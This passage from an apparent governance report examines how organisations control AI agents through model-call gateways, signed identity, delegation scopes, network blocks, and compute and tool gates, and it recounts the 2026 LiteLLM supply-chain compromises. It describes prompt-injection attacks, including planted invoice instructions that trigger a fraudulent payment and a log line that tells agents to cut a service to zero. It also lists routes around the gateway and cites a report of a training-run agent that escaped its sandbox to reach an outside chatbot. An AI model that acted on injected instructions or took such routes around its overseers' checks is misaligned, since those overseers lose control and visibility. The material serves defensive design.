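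A token that names Charlie still doesn't show that he asked for this particular call. He may have signed in hours ago, and the agent may since have read a message from someone else. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) ties each tool call to a specific human message. The user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a fingerprint of the text, a single-use number, and the time, which by default must be within 300 seconds of the gateway's clock. The first verified message ties the session to its sender. Every later tool call must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway applies that sender's permissions. The agent program has its own token, which never stands for a user. A message claiming that the owner has approved something has no effect as an approval unless the owner signed it.

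Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from a study in which researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. Among the models that completed all eight, one refused every attack and the weakest refused three. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that this is unsurprising, since the policy barred the caller from using those tools. A second test, on nine cases from the same study, gives better evidence about identity. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the content of each tool call blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, such as the command line, and a rule that ignores identity must either allow both of them to use it or block both. Kodathala built the content-only version for the comparison instead of running a competing product.

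Signed messages don't stop an attack that arrives under the right person's authority. If a clerk tells the invoice agent to process today's mail and one invoice contains hidden instructions, the agent will cite the clerk's genuine message when it makes the fraudulent payment. In a simulated banking test, aiAuthZ blocked all seven calls the attacker wanted, but it did so with a list of known payees. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models tested.

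The invoice agent may also run overnight, when nobody is sending messages. aiAuthZ allows a designated system identity in place of a human user, but an investigator would then trace the call to another program instead of a person. The signature is also weaker as evidence because the gateway holds a copy of each user's key and could have produced the signature itself.

### Authority passed down a chain

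When the invoice agent gives part of its task to a subagent, the gateway has to know how much of its authority goes along. Token exchange can record the whole chain of who acted for whom. But Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that it does not reduce anyone's permissions along the way, or stop an agent from combining two permitted actions into a forbidden result. Muruaga's design adds both. Each member of the chain has a scope with four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it must not perform in one session. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to a subagent whose role has scope S₂, the gateway gives the subagent

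S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The subagent keeps only the permissions that both scopes contain, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. Suppose the invoice agent may read mail, look up orders and make payments, and it starts a subagent whose role covers looking up orders and sending mail. The subagent may only look up orders. Limits on potential damage also pass down, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the child's limit. Muruaga proves that under these rules no agent in a chain can reach more than the one before it, though it may reach just as much.

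The gateway makes six checks before each tool call:

- the caller has a verifiable identity in the chain;
- the action is within the caller's scope and budget and completes no forbidden combination;
- the request belongs to this task and is not a replay from another;
- a high-impact action has an approval for exactly that action;
- the gateway can record the decision;
- the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

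Muruaga tested the implementation on 99 chains of two to eight steps, and it allowed and refused calls as intended. This mainly shows that the code follows the design. A harder test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one in 609 pairings of a task with an attack. The checks reduced the success rate of attacks that send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting and the tool, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that alter records or bookings. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as writing an entry, so the gateway couldn't tell the two apart.

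The protection depends heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. The gateway tracks combinations only within a session, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it in the next. The checks also interfere with legitimate work. Over 949 pairings, they reduced the agents' completion rate on users' tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval. All the tests used synthetic tasks.

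Muruaga's first check requires every subagent to have an identity that the gateway can verify. A Claude Code subagent has only a label in a header and the credential it shares with its parent, so a gateway would have to either refuse it or treat it as the parent, with all of the parent's permissions.

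## What forces calls through the gateway, and what if the gateway is compromised?

Identity checks apply only to calls that reach the gateway. In the simplest installation, a developer sends an agent's calls there by changing one address in a settings file. The developer can change it back, and so can an agent with permission to edit its own files. An organisation that wants to force calls through the gateway therefore has to close the other routes. It can keep the provider credentials inside the gateway, block other model services on its network, lock the client program's settings, and have the provider reject any request on its account that doesn't come from the gateway.

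### Keeping provider credentials in the gateway

Suppose the team behind the unregistered invoice agent tries to avoid the gateway's refusals by pointing the agent directly at the model provider. The agent has no provider credential, so the provider refuses it too. Withholding the credential requires no control over the network or the agent's machine, because the provider itself refuses the call.

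The gateway must hold the only copy of the provider credentials, though. A company that used hosted models for two years before installing a gateway probably has credentials in old scripts, build systems and laptops, and each one works until somebody revokes it at the provider. Revoking them all and issuing new ones only to the gateway will break some programs that nobody remembered, which is useful because it reveals agents missing from the register. Later exceptions can reopen the gap. For example, a team that follows Redpanda's advice to call the provider directly for batch jobs will again have a working credential outside the gateway.

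This measure also covers only the organisation's own accounts, and some public chatbots don't require a login. According to Anthropic, if an administrator sets the gateway's address in Claude Code without supplying a gateway credential, requests go through the gateway but can still carry the developer's saved Claude login. The developer's own subscription limits and billing then apply. Supplying a gateway credential stops Claude Code from sending the login, but the login stays on the machine.

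### Blocking other models on the network

A network block works regardless of which credentials an agent holds. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes one for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. The network blocks all outgoing traffic except to the gateway, the service that translates host names into network addresses, and a short list of outside hosts. The list has to use host names because outside services often change their numeric addresses. Basic Kubernetes network rules can't match on names, so they can't enforce this list. The agent also has no route to the cluster's control server, so it can change the cluster only through tool servers behind the gateway.

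In Podala Narasimha's example, the agent may still reach one model provider directly. That suits his design, in which the gateway mainly checks tool calls. If the gateway is supposed to check model calls, the organisation has to remove that permission and let only the gateway reach the provider, because otherwise every agent can bypass the gateway. He reports no measurements of how well the design stops attacks.

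The block also has to cover less obvious models, such as a chatbot on an approved website or a model that another team runs on the organisation's own hardware. If an agent can reach even one of these, it can bypass the gateway's control over model calls. Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* covers OpenAI's September 2026 report that an agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot.

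Denying traffic by default is practical for a server that runs one invoice agent. An employee's laptop needs much of the web, so the organisation will probably block a list of known model services there instead. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of exclusion list, because nobody notices when a new service is missing from it. The block may also stop working when the employee takes the laptop home.

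### Locking the client's settings

Some client programs can enforce the gateway address. An administrator can install a managed settings file for Claude Code that sets the gateway's address and uses `allowedProviders` to permit only a custom endpoint. Claude Code then refuses any session that points elsewhere, whether at Anthropic or at a developer's own proxy. Anthropic says a developer can't override the managed address from the command line. These settings still apply when the laptop leaves the office.

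The restriction requires version 2.1.285 or later, and the file doesn't cover every way of running Claude:

- The desktop app reads its gateway address from a separate configuration file.
- Automated build machines need the address and a gateway credential in their own environment.
- A Linux environment inside Windows uses the Windows settings only if an administrator turns that option on.
- No managed setting turns off cloud sessions, so Anthropic refers administrators to its admin console.

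An administrator who tests only the command-line version on an ordinary laptop could miss all of these. Anthropic can send some settings from its own servers, but only over a direct connection, so an organisation whose sessions go through a gateway has to distribute the file itself.

The larger limitation is that these settings control only Claude Code. Another company's coding agent, or a short program the invoice team wrote, never reads the file.

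### Restricting the account to the gateway

The provider could also accept the organisation's credential only from the gateway's network address, or only over a private connection from the gateway. A leaked credential would then fail on any other machine.

The organisation can use this measure only if its provider offers it for that type of account. It also has to give the gateway its own address, because if all office traffic leaves through one shared address, the provider can't tell the gateway from an employee's laptop. The restriction wouldn't affect personal accounts, even with the same provider.

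Each measure blocks a route that the others may leave open:

| Attempt to avoid the gateway | Measure that stops it |
|---|---|
| An agent with no provider credential calls the provider | Keeping provider credentials in the gateway |
| A program on a company server uses a personal account | Network block |
| Claude Code on a company laptop at home uses a personal login | Locked client settings |
| Someone outside the company uses a leaked copy of its provider credential | Restricting the account to the gateway |
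| A team's own program on a laptop at home uses a personal account | None of the four |

### Activity that still misses the gateway

Claude Code sends at least two kinds of request straight to Anthropic even when its model calls go through a gateway. One checks whether fast mode, a setting for quicker responses, is available. The other checks whether a website's domain is safe, for the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic tells operators that the fast-mode check never appears in a gateway's log.

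Neither request gives the agent its next step, so the gap in coverage is small, but an administrator could widen it by accident. On a network that blocks Anthropic's address, fast mode may report a connection error while model calls through the gateway work normally. If the administrator unblocks the address to fix the error, agents can reach Anthropic's models directly. Anthropic documents client settings that restore fast mode behind a gateway, which would be a safer fix.

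AI features inside purchased software are harder to cover. Suppose the company's accounting package includes an assistant that reads invoices and suggests payments. The vendor's server calls the model using the vendor's own account, so the company's network carries only ordinary traffic to the accounting package, and the model calls never reach the company's gateway. No gateway setting can change this, but the company can turn the feature off or ask the vendor in the contract to identify the agents it runs.

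An employee may also run an agent under a personal subscription, perhaps on a personal computer. Those calls appear in neither the gateway's log nor the company's bill from the provider.

An agent can also take some actions without an MCP server. A coding agent can run shell commands on its own machine, and these don't pass through a gateway for tool calls.

Podala Narasimha adds a check at the destination for such cases. In his example, rules inside the cluster's control server forbid agents from deleting a workload or reducing it to zero copies. The rules apply even if an agent bypasses the gateway and calls the control server with a stolen token. But they match only the identities of agents, so they would not block calls made with a token stolen from a human administrator.

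An organisation can't easily measure what share of its model traffic passes through its gateway, because the gateway's log contains only the calls that reached it. The last step in Anthropic's rollout instructions is to check that log for a test message, which confirms that one machine has the right settings. For a broader estimate, the organisation could compare the log with the provider's bill. Calls that were billed but not logged must have used a credential outside the gateway, unless the log lost them. The bill omits calls made through personal accounts and purchased software, so a close match would show good coverage only of the organisation's own account.

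### What an attacker gains by controlling the gateway

Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that it must be tamper-proof. Podala Narasimha assumes the gateway meets this requirement and lists it among the design's trusted components. If an attacker takes over the gateway, the protections that depend on it fail.

An attacker who controls a gateway for model calls could read every prompt and answer that passes through it. They could admit unregistered agents, delete log entries and copy the provider credentials. They could also change a model's answers before they reach the agent. The invoice agent acts on those answers, so the attacker could make it pay the wrong account without altering the agent or the model.

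Keeping all the provider credentials in one place makes the gateway a more attractive target, because a thief no longer has to break into several teams' systems to get them all. But the organisation also knows where its credentials are and can replace them without updating each agent. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the gateway is much better protected than the scripts and laptops that used to hold the credentials.

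LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, had serious security failures in 2026. LiteLLM (2026) describes a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. The gateway inserted the key a caller sent directly into a database query, so a caller could send database commands instead. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attackers exploited the flaw within days of its disclosure and needed no valid credential. Unregistered callers could therefore read the gateway's database and potentially change it.

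Another fault exposed credentials without any attack. LiteLLM reported in March that, with certain custom content filters, the gateway could copy request headers, including any plain-text credentials in them, into its spending logs and traces. Administrators with access to the spending logs could then read the credentials, as could anyone who could view the traces in the monitoring system.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases

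Attackers also published malicious versions of LiteLLM itself twice in seven months. The security firm Socket puts the package's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

The first two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on 24 March 2026 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, server access keys and Kubernetes tokens. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain with a name similar to LiteLLM's.

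According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway part of the package, while in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, including during installation. A build machine that installed 1.82.8 could therefore lose its credentials even if it never used the package.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that a code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM as one of its components. The malware then kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, which prompted an investigation.

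The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build process did not specify which version of Trivy to use and ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes and FutureSearch says 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads, and PyPI counted more than 119,000. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable because it runs the repository and removed the files. The two counts average roughly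 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so most of the difference comes from the different periods they cover.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, since an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't show what the attackers took from that company or whether they used it.

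Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first organisation to publicly confirm it was a victim, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the company described itself as one of thousands of affected firms.

Organisations that ran LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-made copy of the program and its components, were not affected by the March attack because the image specified exact component versions. LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials, paused releases and hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March, it announced version 1.83.0, built with a new release process that had stronger checks.

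The new process failed on 21 October, when LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. PyPI offered it for a little under two hours, and Help Net Security reports that the official gateway images contained it for about two and a half. The private images for enterprise customers were unaffected. The security firm Wiz estimated that the version was downloaded about 49,000 times from PyPI.

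The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of the cause:

1. On 27 May, a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system went into a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the system and took an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories.
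3. The owner's access let the attacker obtain similar tokens from two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

One safeguard added after March might have blocked the final step by allowing only an account tied to a particular office laptop to publish a release. But IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the team had temporarily widened this permission earlier that week so two engineers could ship daily fixes to customers. Early accounts said the attacker had found the tokens in gateway logs, but LiteLLM has since called parts of its first explanation inaccurate or incomplete.

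Wiz found that the October malware queried the database table where the LiteLLM gateway stores provider credentials. According to The Vanguard USA, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models the credentials could reach. Anyone with a working credential of this kind can call models at the victim's expense without registering an agent at the gateway.

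### Limiting the damage

An organisation can avoid many malicious releases by controlling when its gateway software changes. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of every component and a fingerprint of its contents. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) would have accepted the malicious March versions. A team's lock file protects its own builds, but people who install a library the team publishes may still receive the newest LiteLLM.

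PyPI also suggests waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new version. The malicious releases were gone within hours both times, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. But waiting is risky when an update fixes a serious flaw, and attackers exploited LiteLLM's key-checking flaw within days. PyPI therefore advises letting security fixes skip the wait, so someone has to judge which updates qualify. LiteLLM plans to distribute its most urgent fixes privately before it publishes them, so that customers can update before attackers study the change.

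Better publishing credentials offer only partial protection. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature replaces long-lived credentials with short-lived ones tied to a particular release process. FutureSearch argued that this would have prevented the March attack, because the attacker would have had to take over the release process as well. The October attacker did take it over, and the resulting package had a valid signature. A signature can show which system built a package, but not whether an attacker controlled that system.

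An organisation can also plan for a malicious update that gets through. A gateway needs to reach its model providers and few other outside addresses, so the organisation can block the rest. This would have stopped the March malware from sending credentials from a gateway to the imitation domain. If the provider account accepts calls only from the gateway, a stolen credential won't work on the attacker's own machines, though an attacker who can run commands on the gateway could still use it there. Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived cloud credentials, which expire soon after a theft even if nobody replaces them.

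Removing a malicious version therefore isn't enough. A researcher at the security firm Aikido advised anyone who had installed the October release to treat all their credentials as compromised and replace them. The number of credentials to replace depends partly on the gateway's design. A thief couldn't use the hashes that Redpanda stores to impersonate its agents, but a gateway has to send the provider a working credential with each call, so it can't store that credential only as a hash.

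## Does controlling model calls cover more agents than controlling compute or tools?

An organisation could check agents when they call a model, at the hardware that runs the model, or at the tools they act through. The coverage of each check is the share of running agents whose calls it can detect and refuse. Many companies mainly use hosted models, which a provider runs and customers reach over a network. For these companies, checking agents at model calls covers far more of them than checking at the company's own hardware. It may also cover more than checking at tools, depending on how many agents use systems the company controls.

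### The case for gating model calls

The argument has three steps:

1. An agent needs an answer from a model for each new decision.
2. The answer comes from an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests for a model.
3. Whoever controls every endpoint an agent can reach can therefore refuse that agent, whatever its code and whatever machine it runs on.

Controlling model calls could cover more agents than controlling compute or tools, because agents differ in almost everything except that they call a model. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Agent Lightning*. To train the models inside working agents, they had the agents call a model on the team's training server. They did this with agents built on three different frameworks and report that the agents' code needed almost no changes. A gateway would also work by redirecting agents' model calls.

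The claim that every new decision needs a model call is partly true by definition. Luo and colleagues define an agent as any software that calls a language model at least once while it runs, including programs that follow a fixed sequence of steps. An invoice program might call a model once to read the supplier and the amount, then match the order and pay with ordinary code. A gateway covers this program because it can refuse that one call. But if the administrator revokes the program's identity just after the call, the payment still goes ahead. The claim is therefore better evidence that a gateway covers many agents than that it can stop one partway through a task.

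Most agents use an endpoint because, as Luo and colleagues explain, language models need so much computing power that they typically run on powerful servers. Agents reach these servers over a network, whether a commercial provider or the user runs them. But a small model can load inside the agent's own program on a laptop, in which case the agent sends no model requests that a gateway could intercept.

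The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "every endpoint an agent can reach". An agent may use several models, each with its own address, and the organisation controls only some of the addresses it can reach. How much these gaps matter depends on why agents use them. If teams miss the gateway only through carelessness, a gateway that controls 95 out of 100 endpoints will probably catch most of their agents, but someone who wants to avoid it needs only one of the other five.

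*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a checkpoint for agents' actions and considers it complete only if the agent has no other way to act. The paper counts every process that runs for the agent as part of the agent, including the model, the code that drives the model, and anything either of them starts. By this standard, a gateway doesn't fully cover a registered coding agent that can write a script to query a public chatbot, because the gateway has no record of the script, which counts as part of the agent.

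An organisation could therefore claim complete coverage only if it had isolated the agent's machine, and the claim would be only as reliable as the isolation. *Governed MCP* states a similar condition for its narrower claim about tool calls, which assumes that the software confining the agent's code works correctly.

### Gating the hardware

A compute gate blocks work from starting on processors or accelerators (chips specialised for AI) unless someone has registered it. The argument for it resembles the one for a model gate but has a firmer premise, which is that every answer from a model requires computation, even when the model is inside the agent's own program. Anyone who controlled all the hardware could therefore refuse every agent.

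No company controls all the hardware, and a company that uses hosted models doesn't own the accelerators that run them. When the invoice agent calls a model to choose its next step, the provider's accelerators do most of the computation. The company's machine runs only the agent's loop, which needs so little computing power that a laptop, an old office server or a cheap rented machine is enough. A compute gate could cover the loop only by requiring registration for every program on every ordinary processor, and administrators would still have to work out which of those programs were agents.

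A compute gate works better for models that a company runs on its own accelerators, because an unregistered model can't start there, whatever credentials or network routes the agents have. However, the gate can't easily tell one agent from another. If 60 agents share one model server, the accelerators run that server as a single job, so the gate can only allow or refuse the whole job. Stopping it because one agent misbehaves also cuts off the other 59, along with any employees who use the same model for chat.

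*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much companies that rent out computing power could learn about their customers' work. Six such companies said in interviews that they often already collect technical data, such as how busy the chips are and how machines communicate with each other. The paper concludes that this data is probably enough to recognise large-scale training and large-scale inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

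In tests, classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. The researchers mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind wouldn't identify an agent. It could show that a model was answering many requests, but those requests might come from agents, a customer-service chatbot or employees asking questions. According to Heim and colleagues, a computing company can easily cut off a customer's account, but it can't cut off one model without looking at the customer's code or data. "Confidential computing", in which the hardware lets a customer prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest, might eventually change this, but proof of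 which model is running doesn't show who is calling it.

Small computing jobs are also cheaper to disguise. Heim and colleagues point out that hiding a training run wastes computing power, which could be too expensive when the run costs tens of millions of dollars. Wasting the same share of computing power would hardly deter someone running a model for one agent.

A compute gate is probably most useful for supporting a model gate. The company can refuse to start a model server on its accelerators unless the server accepts requests only from the gateway. The gateway can then identify the 60 agents individually, while the compute gate stops a team from quietly starting a second server that bypasses the gateway.

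### Gating the tools

A tool gate sits in front of the systems that agents act on. If every protected system rejects unregistered callers, an unregistered agent can't use any of them, no matter which model it uses or where that model runs. A tool gate is therefore the company's best chance of covering an agent whose model runs in a software vendor's data centre or inside a program on a laptop, but it covers such an agent only when the agent tries to use a protected system.

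Podala Narasimha considers the tool boundary the most important point of control and treats a gate on model endpoints as optional. In one of his attack examples, an attacker writes a line in a log telling any agent that reads it to free up capacity by reducing a shop's checkout service to zero copies. The agent that reads the log is registered, so a model gate that checked only identity would forward its calls, including the one in which the model adopts the attacker's instruction. The tool gateway refuses the resulting command because its policy forbids setting the number of copies to zero. If someone had misconfigured that policy, the cluster's own rule against zero copies would still apply.

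Tool gates need many more rules than model gates because model calls mostly look alike, while each tool has its own actions and ways of causing damage. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission to delete records in bulk. Tools don't declare their side effects, and MCP standardises how an agent makes a call without guaranteeing how the tool will carry it out. The operator therefore has to sort calls into those it can reverse, those it can compensate for, and those it can't undo, and require higher authority for the last group. Each new system adds to this work, and agents can freely use any system outside the gate.

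An agent could also pass as a person by using a service's website instead of its API, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*. The service could still refuse the request, but it might have no reason to. They suggest tests that distinguish people from software, or proof of human identity for high-risk actions, though they acknowledge that an agent might forge or steal identity documents. They expect many developers to keep using APIs because these are more convenient. That may be true of a careless team, but it offers little reassurance about someone who wants to hide an agent.

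### A hypothetical company with 1,000 agents

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the gates combine. Each group of agents is counted under the first gate that covers it.

| Where the agents get their answers | Agents | First gate to cover them | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider, through the company's gateway | 700 | Model gate | 700 |
| A provider, using credentials that bypass the gateway | 120 | Model gate, once the company withdraws those credentials | 820 |
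| A self-hosted model on the company's accelerators | 60 | Compute gate | 880 |
| A model inside purchased software | 80 | Tool gate, if they touch internal systems | Up to 960 |
| A model on an employee's laptop | 40 | Tool gate, if they touch internal systems | Up to 1,000 |

The model gate initially covers 70% of agents. Withdrawing the 120 direct credentials stops those 120 agents from running outside the gate. Coverage rises to 82% if every affected team registers its agents, or to about 80% (700 of the remaining 880) if the teams all shut their agents down instead.

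The compute gate adds the 60 agents on company accelerators, which leaves 120 uncovered. If 50 of those read company mailboxes or use the company's payment system, a tool gate raises total coverage to 930. The 70 that no gate covers might include an accounting assistant whose vendor holds both the model and the invoices, or a laptop agent that summarises files already on its disk.

The order of the table favours the model gate, because each later gate is counted only for the agents that earlier ones missed. The compute gate would cover just 60 agents on its own. A tool gate on its own would cover every agent that touches an internal system, including many of the 700. If more than 820 of the 1,000 agents touch one, the tool gate covers more agents than the model gate. This is plausible, since companies mostly build agents to work with their own data.

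The model gate would still let the company build one checkpoint instead of protecting every system separately, and refuse an unregistered agent before it tried to act.

A different mix would change the result. A bank that ran all its models on its own accelerators could cover nearly all its agents with a compute gate, but it could block them only by cutting off a whole model server. If it also put those servers behind a gateway, it could block the same agents individually.

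The percentages also depend on what counts as an agent. If one registered agent starts 50 subagents that all use the gateway, the gateway covers 750 of the company's 1,050 agents. Coverage rises from 70% to 71.4% although nobody has improved the controls. The percentages also weight every agent equally, so an agent that can pay suppliers counts the same as one that tidies meeting notes.

A real company would also struggle to fill in the table, because the gateway's register would list only the first 700.

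### Identifying and stopping an agent

A gate may cover an agent without being able to identify it or end its work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes "mediation", which is observing an action and comparing it with policy, from "enforcement", which is blocking, changing or reversing the action. A gateway in audit-only mode can mediate every call that reaches it, but it refuses none, so it provides no coverage in the sense used here.

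Attribution means working out which agent made a call and who is responsible for it. The gates differ in this respect, and also in what happens after they refuse a call:

| Gate | Whom it can identify | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The registered agent, if it has its own credential | The agent gets no new decisions, but scripts already running continue |
| Compute | The account or job, but usually not the agent | The model stops for everyone who uses it |
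| Tool | The caller's account on that system, which may belong to a person or a vendor | One action fails, and the agent can try something else |

If one vendor supplies all 80 of the agents inside purchased software, the company's mail system may recognise only that vendor's account. The tool gate can then refuse all 80 but can't identify the one that is misbehaving.

Gates also differ in how much of an agent's work they can record. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for a company that runs an agent, or the model behind it, as a service. The deployer can in principle inspect all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a tool's operator receives only the requests to that tool. A bank would record the invoice agent's payment but not the email that prompted it. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would have to match the bank's records with records kept elsewhere. Chan and colleagues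 propose attaching an identifier to an agent's requests, which would make the matching easier.

Some problems are visible only in the combined records of several agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of collusion, where a group of agents coordinates to keep prices high. Each agent's log may look normal on its own. A company gateway that handles all the agents' model calls would have the relevant records in one place, while separate tools would each have only some of them.

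Even a full record may not explain an agent's behaviour. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that the reasoning an agent writes out might not reflect how it operates, and that agents work at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring. Even if a gateway logs every call, investigators may be unable to read the logs in time or rely on the explanations in them.

To stop an agent completely, an organisation needs control over everything the agent can do. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking an agent's identity stops it even if its process keeps running. This works only because his design sends all the agent's actions through checkpoints. An agent could still use a system outside those checkpoints if it had a working credential for that system.

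### Coverage across many companies

A government or industry body that wanted to cover agents everywhere would face a larger version of the endpoint problem, because the endpoints belong to many different companies. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed starting with deployers, which they thought probably handled a "substantial fraction" of agent activity, though not all of it, because only deployers offered the most capable models and using a service could be easier than running a model oneself. They gave no figure, and the size of the fraction now depends partly on how good self-hosted models have become.

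Chan and colleagues also noted that a user might get around separate checks by each provider by combining systems from several deployers into one agent, because each system might seem too insignificant on its own to justify checks. The invoice agent could use one provider's model to read invoices and another's to choose payments. Each provider could refuse to handle its part, but neither would know what the whole agent was doing.

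Chan and colleagues suggest that computing companies and tool providers could help with agents that run without a deployer. A computing company could notice a large deployment and ask the customer to prove that it keeps adequate records of its agents. A tool provider such as a bank could refuse any agent that lacked an identifier from a trusted deployer. Chan and colleagues expect computing companies to help only with deployments large enough to notice, so a single agent on a rented machine would probably go undetected.

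Heim and colleagues propose a broader role for computing companies, which would protect AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing, and enforce rules by cutting off access. But their proposal excludes services that offer a ready-made model, which are the services an agent calls when it uses a hosted model. They say only that the same powers might help regulate such services. They also expect weaker checks where an AI developer owns its data centres, because the company would be verifying itself.

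The two 2024 papers therefore agree that controls on computing suit large-scale work. Neither supports using a compute gate to cover every ordinary agent. Heim co-wrote both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

Later work pays more attention to how people use models after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track heavy use of closed models, which are not available for download, and report unauthorised cases to regulators. It predicts that broader controls of this kind will work less well than controls on initial training, partly because of advances in spreading computation across many machines. A threshold for heavy use would also miss the invoice agent, which needs only three model calls per invoice.

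Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would matter less if AI systems used much more computation to answer each request. A downloaded model is less useful to someone who can't afford the computing power for good answers. More agents might then depend on hosted models, whose providers could refuse their calls. Ord also expects such a shift to reduce the need for data centres with very large power supplies. That could spread the work across more sites and make access to compute harder to control. These predictions apply if companies use the extra computation to serve customers. Ord finds the effects more ambiguous if they use it to train new models.

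*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) responds most directly to Heim and colleagues. It argues that their case for regulating through computing companies extends from training runs to model calls, because the same companies handle both. Checking customers is harder for model calls, however, because the calls arrive in huge numbers and often come from programs, while training involves a few identifiable customers with long jobs. Ansari also warns that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave open-weight models ungoverned.

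Ansari rated 20 controls on the use of models and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial use, which means only that the technology exists. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. None of the 20 controls was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys its own models.

Ansari's paper also argues that controls on hardware can replace controls on model calls under certain conditions. In the hypothetical company, this works for the 60 agents on company accelerators, where the company can control both the server and the calls to it. It does not work for the 700 agents that use hosted models through the gateway, because the company does not control the hardware that runs those models.

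Wider coverage also reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of companies dominate the computing market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Ansari adds that inspecting individual model calls intrudes on users more directly than inspecting training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that one way to limit the intrusion is to require identifiers only for certain tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Such a rule would leave most agents uncovered, including the invoice agent, but would still apply to a self-hosted agent that tried to use one of those platforms.

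## How do self-hosted models escape the gateway, and how many agents does that affect?

A gateway can refuse a model call only if someone other than the agent's team controls the model. An employer can stop the team behind the unregistered invoice agent from using hosted models by withholding the provider credential and blocking the network route. But if the team downloads an open-weight model, it has the trained parameters on its own disk and needs no provider credential. If the agent runs on the same machine as the model, its requests never leave that machine.

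If the local server accepts the same request format, the developer only has to replace one network address to move the agent off the gateway, just as they would to connect it to one. The agent's calls then stop appearing in the gateway's log, as if the agent had stopped working.

Releasing a model's parameters is also irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, explains that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, because copies may exist on private systems anywhere. Similarly, a gateway administrator who revokes the invoice agent's identity can't stop it from using a local copy to make decisions.

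### Four places where a downloaded model can run

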